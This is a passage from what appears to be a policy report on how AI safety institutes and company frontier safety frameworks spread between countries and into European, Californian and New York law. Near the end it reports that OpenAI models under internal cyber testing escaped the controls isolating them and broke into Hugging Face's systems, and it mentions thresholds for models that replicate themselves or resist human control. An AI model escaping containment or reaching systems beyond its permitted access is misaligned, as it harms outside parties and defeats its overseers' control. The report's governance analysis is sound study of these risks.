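| Australia | 2025 (announced) | Federal industry department | A$29.9m | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | 2026 | Two existing federal agencies | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

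The last two columns nearly always agree, so they are closer to one choice than two. A "yes" for voluntary access does not mean that any developer has granted access. Countries differed most in their institutions' remit and host.

They also spent much less than Britain. Most followers adopted the British idea with budgets closer to that of the United States. In autumn 2024, CSIS found that annual budgets in the Network were around $10 million and that the more established institutes had roughly 20 to 30 staff.

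### Japan, Singapore and the European Union

Japan's institute is the closest to the first design, but it also drew on earlier Japanese work. Japan had led the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI governance in 2023, and the new institute built on the economy ministry's existing guidelines for businesses that use AI. Araujo and colleagues call it "downstream" in evaluations because it planned to use tests from abroad, so it depends on foreign institutes continuing to produce them.

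Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute. The centre had received its set-up money in 2022, before any such institute existed. Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it had become similar to the institutes elsewhere. However, Singapore also produced Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models, and six months after the designation CSIS listed Singapore's institute with those of Britain and the United States among the more mature ones. Relabelling a body that already has relevant staff may produce a working institute sooner than founding a new one.

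European lawmakers began designing an institution for AI in 2021, two years before the British taskforce, so the EU AI Office's legal powers cannot be a reaction to the British design. The AI Act formally gives these powers to the European Commission, which exercises them through the Office. The Office can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

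The Act postponed these enforcement powers until August 2026, so for its first two and a half years the Office also worked largely through cooperation. During that time it joined the Network and set up a safety unit, which officials told CSIS they expected to have about 50 staff. Araujo and colleagues doubted that the unit would work at the frontier of evaluations unless it partnered with Britain and the United States. The Office may therefore have borrowed techniques from institutes whose legal position differed from its own. CSIS saw an opportunity for Washington because the Office had to draw up a code of practice for developers, almost all of them American, and might use the Network's methods if they were ready in time. Companies could then meet a legal duty partly by using a test that a voluntary institute had designed.

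### Canada and South Korea

In April 2024, Canada pledged C$50 million for an institute, which it opened in November. The federal innovation department runs it, but much of the research goes through two older organisations, the National Research Council and the research funder CIFAR. South Korea announced its plans at the Seoul summit in May and also opened its institute in November, inside a state-funded electronics research institute.

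Both kept the narrow remit and the lack of powers. South Korea later gave its institute a basis in statute, which neither London nor Washington had done in 2024, through its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The science ministry enforces the act, and the institute still cannot compel a developer, but a minister who wanted to abolish the arrangement would now have to deal with the law as well as the budget.

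### India, France and China

Araujo and colleagues had predicted a possible second wave of institutes that would give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI, and thought it might appeal to developing countries. They pointed to India, where the debate centred on health, education and agriculture. In January 2025 the Indian government announced an institute on a hub-and-spoke model. A hub within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, commissions work from universities and other partners, which are the spokes. Much of this work concerns bias, privacy and deepfakes in Indian settings, with less emphasis on whether a frontier model could help build a weapon. India adapted the model fairly deeply, keeping the name and the lack of powers but changing the structure and the subject.

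France announced its institute, INESIA, a day after India. The groundwork began in May 2024, when the national metrology laboratory and Inria, the computer science institute, started a joint programme to evaluate general-purpose models. INESIA added the national cybersecurity agency and a government unit that analyses digital platforms, but the government created no new legal entity. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer it. INESIA is partly a new name for existing bodies, but they had not previously worked on frontier models under common direction.

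China's body is the hardest to classify. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, and presented itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart to the institutes. It joins existing organizations: universities, laboratories and a think tank under the industry ministry. Its members have close ties to the state, but the association is not a government department with its own testing staff. An earlier group, the Chinese AI Safety Network, had even weaker links to the state. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it, an English-language website but no Chinese one, and no clear sign that the network had given anything to the projects described on the site.

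An English-only website suggests that the founders built the structure for a foreign audience, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by ceremonial form. It would be unfair to assume the same of the later association, whose members do test models. The association has no powers, but Chinese developers are still subject to control by the country's internet regulator, which has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023. Britain's institute also had no powers, but it was the main state body for frontier models.

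### The Seoul Statement and the Network

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is the most important document in the spread of the institutes. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to it on 21 May 2024. It describes institutes as bodies that facilitate "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The list omits regulation, and because of the "and/or", an institute could meet the description by performing only one of these functions. The UK government also published the accompanying Seoul Declaration, in which leaders promised to nurture networks between such organisations.

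UKTIN's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI safety institutes* described the future members as publicly backed institutions "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". This wording makes the British institute the reference point, although the British had an obvious reason to put Britain first in their own announcement.

According to the Atlantic Council, Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes at the time of the signing, and the European Union had its AI Office. Of the other six signatories, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea each announced or opened a body of their own in the next 27 months. Italy did not, though this seems to reflect inaction more than rejection of the idea.

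Some of these governments had made up their minds before they signed, so five out of six is weaker evidence that the Statement worked than it looks. Canada had pledged its money the month before, and the French evaluation programme began in the same month as the summit. The Statement probably had more influence on Australia and Germany, which had no institute under way. The Australian Government agreed to all three of the summit's outcome documents but did not announce its institute until November 2025. The institute is part of the industry department and is meant to test advanced models and advise existing regulators on harms to the public.

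Mimetic isomorphism fits the Statement better than coercive isomorphism, because the governments endorsed a type of organisation before they could know its results. Coercive isomorphism fits poorly because no one could punish a signatory for doing nothing. Once the governments had signed, advocates at home could hold their ministers to the public promise.

Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, launched the Network at the same summit. Italy and Germany were potential members because they had signed the Statement, but in September 2024 Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya, which had not signed it, would be the final member for the time being. The Network therefore had ten members, nine countries and the European Union, when it first met that November. In December 2025 it took its present name and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts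 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It still had the same ten members, which did not include India, China or Germany, when it met in Seoul in mid-2026 (UK AISI, 2026).

The Network did not admit only countries with an institute. Australia and Kenya both joined without one, and Australia took another year to announce its own. Such a requirement would have made the invitation a form of coercive pressure, because members controlled access to joint tests and shared methods. The Network did, however, create a visible group that a country could be outside. In March 2025, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025) argued that Germany had to catch up because only it and Italy remained outside. This appeal to what other countries had done belongs to the mimetic type.

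### Partnerships, staff and advice

Before the Network existed, governments made bilateral agreements. The British and American institutes signed theirs in April 2024 and said they would explore exchanging staff. Britain then formed AI safety partnerships with Canada and France, and the US centre opened a technical dialogue with the EU AI Office on model evaluation tools. These agreements fit normative isomorphism best, because people who develop tests together come to agree on what makes a test competent. They are weaker evidence of a common institutional design, because Canada worked with Britain before opening a fairly similar institute, but France, which also worked with Britain, federated four existing bodies under its security secretariat.

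An agreement to explore exchanges also doesn't show that anyone moved. Advice is easier to document, and some of it came from lobbyists. In March 2025 the Kira Center, the Berlin think tank where Fox and Leicht worked, entered its campaign in the German parliament's lobbying register. In that entry, Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the center asked for an institute on the international model that would be an independent scientific body, not a regulator. In its own entry in August 2026, Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI supported a German institute and offered its experience from abroad.

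OpenAI's offer resembles normative isomorphism, in which professionals carry a design from one employer to the next, except that here a company carries the design. A company also has a commercial interest in which version of the institute a country adopts, because an institute that needs a developer's consent to test its models can support the developer's safety claims but cannot stop a release.

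### Germany decides late

Germany is the most informative case because it chose last. By 2026 its government could draw on more than two years of British experience, the AI Office offered a rival design, and a European law was in force. There was less uncertainty by then, so Germany should have had less reason to imitate other countries.

The campaign for a German institute nevertheless relied heavily on comparisons with other countries. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), called for an institute in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) and said that other major AI nations were a step ahead. When the decision came, Bitkom (2026) welcomed it and said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.

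Germany also had a more practical reason to consider its own institute. In spring 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and the German government at first had no access to it. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from CERTAIN, a research centre connected to DFKI, noted that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. A German official could reasonably conclude that Britain had gained something from its institute, which makes this a case of learning more than emulation.

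Having an institute was not enough, however. Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and France also had institutes, and by CERTAIN's account none of them was involved. The British institute presumably stood out because of its size and technical reputation, and perhaps because of Britain's close security ties with the United States. Bitkom argued similarly that developers voluntarily gave the UK institute unreleased models because they benefited from its competence, and that a German body would need money and researchers of the same standard.

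On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found an AI safety institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would pool the state's capacity to analyse modern models, previously a task of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The next day dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) described it as "modelled on the British institute" and reported that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted to bring together world-leading experts. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a legal analysis by Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), also traces the institute's inspiration to Britain and adds that the decision implemented the commitment Germany had made in Seoul two years earlier.

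Germany's AI Safety Institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). At first it is a "virtual" body built around a core from two existing agencies. The BSI covers cybersecurity, while the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates networks including telecommunications and energy, covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The core was already exchanging information with the French and British institutes and the AI Office.

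For now, the German institute is partly a new name for work the BSI was already doing. Slides from November 2025, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), describe a BSI site in Saarbrücken, open since 2021, with two AI units and about 30 staff. Most institutes in the Network had no more staff than that in 2024.

### How British is the German institute?

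Bitkom's blueprint borrowed directly from the British taskforce. Bitkom proposed a high-performance technology start-up within government, which closely echoes Hogarth's description of the taskforce, and cited Hogarth's first progress report. It also based its proposed budget on the British one, at €100 million or more for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, released in stages as top researchers joined. But Bitkom is an association of more than 2,300 companies, and the government has not adopted its plan. The government first adopted a shared project of two established authorities, which is close to the opposite of a start-up.

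Germany would find it difficult to copy the British approach to hiring, because federally funded bodies may not normally pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the agency that finances high-risk inventions. A special 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself when higher pay is necessary, and lets it carry 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation across financial years. A new company would have these freedoms only if parliament granted them. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure.

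Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden, Bonn and Saarbrücken all had supporters who wanted the institute there, and the Saarland offered to cover the rent for a time. The German government chose Berlin, but only for the first phase. A permanent site would give the institute local defenders, which a virtual body lacks.

Germany kept the British institute's lack of regulatory powers, but for a different reason. Britain had no AI law and no regulator responsible for frontier models. Germany already had both, since the AI Act gives the AI Office authority over general-purpose models and BNetzA a central role in national enforcement. A German institute with its own powers would have duplicated theirs. Pralle and colleagues argue that a national testing body still has a purpose because national security remains each member state's responsibility, while the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union's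 market.

BNetzA and the BSI both hold enforcement powers in their own fields, and Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will not confide in an institute run by two agencies with such powers. A developer might fear, for instance, that BNetzA would use what it learned from a voluntary test to ask the European Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute pass on only general findings about frontier risks and withhold confidential information about particular developers.

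Wählisch worries about the reverse, that the institute will find a serious threat and nothing will follow, and therefore proposes that Germany decide in advance which authority can demand a correction and when the BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must become involved. The two proposals conflict, because a strict barrier would protect access by withholding findings that regulators might need to act on. A possible compromise is a duty to report only the gravest dangers, but developers would then have to trust the institute's judgement of which dangers qualify.

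### A narrow or a broad remit?

The sharpest dispute in Germany was over what the institute should study. Bitkom wanted it to examine AI's cyberattack capabilities, the help AI could give with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the authorities already responsible for them. Bitkom argued mainly that a narrow mission would protect the institute's technical reputation and keep politicians from using it for other ends.

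Researchers from DFKI and several partner institutions had prepared a broader concept. According to Wählisch, it would extend the remit to privacy, ethics and human oversight, and to the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers, told CERTAIN that Germany should avoid building another isolated centre. He wanted an umbrella structure to connect standards bodies, developers, German industry, science and the authorities. Such a structure resembles the French and Indian arrangements more than the British one.

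Bitkom is right that Germany has regulators for data protection and consumer rights, and that a small team cannot master every effect of AI. But those regulators may lack the skills to examine a large model, and an institute barred from working on data protection and consumer rights could not easily help them. The Australian design is a compromise, with an institute that tests advanced models and also advises regulators on everyday harms.

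The government has so far given each side part of what it wanted. The first phase concentrates on cyber risks and, increasingly, on loss of control. The digital ministry has promised that a second phase will cover more subjects and have more capacity, and the institute is also to assess AI's opportunities and share its findings with business and civil society. The scope and budget of the second phase are not settled. Pralle and colleagues think this delay is harmful, since a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model will want to know if its scientific partner might later become more like a regulator.

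## How did company safety frameworks become a model for other companies and for law?

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and two years later a European code of practice and a Californian law both called for the largest developers to have one.

### The five steps

To write a framework, a company names a risk, works out how a model could contribute to it, and then sets a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the weapons threshold that Anthropic used until February 2026. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

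Next, the company tests the model. Developers combine several tests because no single one can show how much the model would help a person. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how useful the model was to novices, checked whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers to a public set of biology questions. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, because a patient attacker may get it to do things it failed to do in a careless test.

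If the model crosses the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Others restrict what users can do, for example with filters that block questions about making a pathogen. If the safeguards fall short, the company holds back the release, and for the most dangerous abilities it may also have to stop developing the model. These rules are set early so that the company chooses its response before it has a finished model to sell.

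### Three original frameworks

METR, the evaluator formerly known as ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to try it. Anthropic adapted its AI Safety Levels from laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Its policy similarly required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The analogy is imperfect because biologists usually know which organism they are about to handle, while a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

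Anthropic's original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the policy, starting a "race to the top" in which such policies became industry standards or informed laws. Its page on the policy's history (2026) states that risk governance should be "exportable".

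OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). The framework graded models from low to critical in four categories, including persuasion. Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. It used "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The three companies used different names and scales but the same reasoning.

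Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging the other two. The dates are consistent with this, and there is some documentary evidence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) acknowledges that the "broader conversation" about such frameworks informed it, and the April 2026 version cites pages by METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government. These citations show which documents Google DeepMind considered relevant by then, but not what its staff had read in early 2024. METR's role is easier to establish because it had proposed the general idea before any company had a policy.

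### From a summit promise to law

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The governments had thus turned the main parts of three companies' policies into a promise by companies from several continents.

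By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. Its index of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on devices. Most of the frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline, so the promise probably mattered. But companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

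The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was the first link between the template and binding law. A developer whose models pose systemic risk can sign the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must then give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code adopted capability thresholds, which it calls risk tiers, along with safeguards, security for model weights and a decision on whether to proceed. It also requires that tiers be measurable and that the model not yet have reached at least one of them. Every signatory must assess the same four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories report to the AI Office on each model and on serious incidents. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act.

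California's law, SB 53, followed in September 2025. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who disclose dangers. The most important addition is the duty to comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law lets each company set its own thresholds and doesn't require a pause when a model crosses one.

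New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has the same core. Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as building on California's framework, so one legislature openly took its design from another. New York set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its financial services department. The bill the legislature passed in June would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final agreement dropped this ban, which was the part closest to the pause in the company policies. Both states also use a training compute threshold to decide which developers their laws cover.

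A Chinese version appeared in the same month as the European code. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework intended for developers in general. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Its publication shows that the template could spread to a country whose government had designed its AI rules quite differently. The framework is voluntary, however, and its publication is not evidence that Chinese companies follow it.

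### Similar headings, different commitments

METR compared twelve policies to see how many contained each of nine elements. Its counts date from December 2025, before Anthropic's major revision.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
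| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere had only four. The elements that every company adopted are the easiest to adopt, because a company can promise accountability or future updates in general terms, but a threshold or a condition for halting development could one day force it to give up a product.

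METR drew up the first edition of this comparison in August 2024, when few policies existed. Its counts therefore measure how far later companies resemble the early ones, and would miss anything useful that a newcomer invented. They also show only whether a policy includes an element. Cohere's policy, for example, includes deployment safeguards, but it covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and has no threshold for dangerous capabilities.

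Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the same twelve companies in much more detail. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34 per cent and Cohere worst with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They calculated that a company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

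These percentages do not measure how safe the companies are, because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience, the scoring involves judgement, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The 54 per cent figure is more informative than the low median because it does not depend on comparing AI with nuclear power. Every practice behind it was already in some AI company's published framework, so no company could say it was new to the industry.

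The companies copied selectively. If they had copied the best example available, their scores would be much closer to 54 per cent. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. The immaturity of AI science doesn't easily explain this gap, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without new science. METR had found accountability measures in all twelve policies, yet the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

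Most companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. All the companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping a company learn internally than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

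This is good evidence that companies copied the form of a framework more readily than its substance. But it does not establish decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, because both comparisons cover only documents, and the level of detail in a document is not a reliable guide to what the company does. Some companies have changed their work because of their frameworks. To meet its own level 3 standard, Anthropic built filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and switched on the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

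### How the originals changed

The original frameworks have changed over time. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. When it revised the policy in 2024, it admitted that it had not met every requirement of the first version. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, and stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It also changed the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a checkpoint that only prompts further study.

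In the more extensive revision of February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved its most demanding safeguards to the second category. It no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

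Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the American government had become less interested in safety rules. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

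The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the pause in conditional form. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards, where a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

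The company also added duties that make the new policy stronger than the first on transparency. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and commission a review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Under some conditions, outside experts must examine the risk report without the redactions made in the public version.

Critics paid more attention to Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the policy had plainly been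 written as unconditional. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could revise the policy. But competitors and governments can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes burdensome, and other companies had used Anthropic's policy as a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion on the ground that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the first version's critical threshold had described content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

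In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor the model during training and testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

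OpenAI later confirmed the critical rating, the first for any of its models, but judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It released Astra on 3 September 2026 with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The framework therefore changed what the company did, at considerable cost, but left OpenAI to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough.

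An incident the same summer exposed a gap in the template. During internal cybersecurity tests, other OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many framework safeguards apply when a company decides whether to release a model, and this harm came before any such decision. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by mid-August.

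Google DeepMind has mostly made its framework stricter. In September 2025 it added levels for harmful manipulation and for models that might resist human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, reports that the company now starts to assess and reduce some risks before a model reaches a critical level. The update also requires stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminals where a stolen model could be misused. The three original policies are less alike than they were in 2024, although Anthropic says the principles behind all three helped inform the same laws.

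### Do the laws now require more than the companies promise?

The European code covers some risks that companies' main frameworks do not. It requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, but OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its main framework. OpenAI therefore published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May (OpenAI 2026), which explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules and covers both manipulation and loss of control. The code also covers cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's current policy has no threshold. Anthropic, too, uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its own policy.

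Having two sets of documents may weaken the link between a company's promises and the law. California punishes a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. If that framework is the compliance document, a company could probably abandon a promise made only in its voluntary policy without breaking the state's rule. Companies also have innocent reasons for the split, since a voluntary policy can stay short and concentrate on the worst dangers. Still, the threat of a fine gives lawyers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the compliance document, which a court might read.

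California and New York require less than the early company policies did about when a developer must stop. A developer has to explain how it decides whether safeguards are adequate, but neither law makes it halt if they are not. In 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, and California's law did not keep that promise in force. A developer can still materially change the framework the law requires, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that outsiders could not tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments when companies gave no reasons.

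The European code goes further, because signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. European rules thus kept a requirement from the company template that Anthropic has since made conditional on what competitors do. Each signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge its judgement and, since August 2026, enforce the Act. How much more the code requires in practice will depend on whether the Office is willing to reject a signatory's assessment.

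The laws have therefore made it hard for a large developer to have no framework, but the thresholds inside the frameworks remain easy to change. The companies' frequent revisions suggest that copying did not fix the early thresholds in place. The assumption that each developer should define the danger it will test for has lasted.

### Should everyone use the same thresholds?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common minimum for companies' safety thresholds, with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter limits, and independent auditors could check whether a model had crossed the minimum. The researchers argue that outsiders cannot compare thresholds that companies define in different terms and check with private tests. A company can then choose a weaker threshold while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, which puts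 pressure on those rivals to do the same.

Expected harm would be the common unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each type of attack, the expected yearly harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. The calculation compares this figure with and without AI and adds up the differences across all types of attack.

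Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. The method also adjusts for who can access the model. If limiting it to vetted users cut the added harm to a fifth, that harm would fall to $50 million. Releasing the weights could raise the added harm above $250 million, because anyone could then remove the model's safeguards.

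Anterola and colleagues find that, among misuse risks, a common minimum is most feasible for cybersecurity. OpenAI's "high" level and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, although OpenAI defines its level by what a model can do and Google DeepMind by the damage that would follow. OpenAI's "critical" level has no equivalent at the other two companies. The numbers are much less settled than the wording. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The researchers' values for success rates and access are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

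For biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number. For automated AI research they suggest measuring whether a new model breaks the previous trend in AI progress. Anthropic already uses a similar measure, counting the threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. If the normal yearly gain were equivalent to nine times more computing, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

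Anthropic's experience with this definition is also a good argument against fixing thresholds early. The company clarified it in April 2026 because readers could not tell whether it referred to progress itself or to researchers' productivity. In July it changed the definition again to deal with a case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down. A legislature that had copied the February wording would have enacted a definition that Anthropic then revised twice in less than five months. Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological weapons in May.

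Waiting has a drawback, however. Private thresholds have changed partly because companies learned more and partly because competitors pressured them, and outsiders often can't separate the two. A legal minimum would protect careful companies from being undercut by careless ones, the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening the pause. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should eventually judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety.

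The two sides disagree more about numbers than about measurement. Governments could require companies to report results in a common form now, and set a binding minimum only for risks where the evidence supports one. Cybersecurity is the most likely place to start, but even there the minimum would need a review date. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for harmonised rules on company transparency and for policy that governments repeatedly strengthen as they learn, but it does not propose a common capability threshold.

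## How did one number for training compute enter so many laws?

The main compute thresholds in law barely changed between 2024 and 2026, while companies rewrote their capability thresholds several times. Nearly all of the legal thresholds use either 10²⁶ operations, from the American executive order of October 2023, or 10²⁵, from the European Union's AI Act.

### Counting the operations

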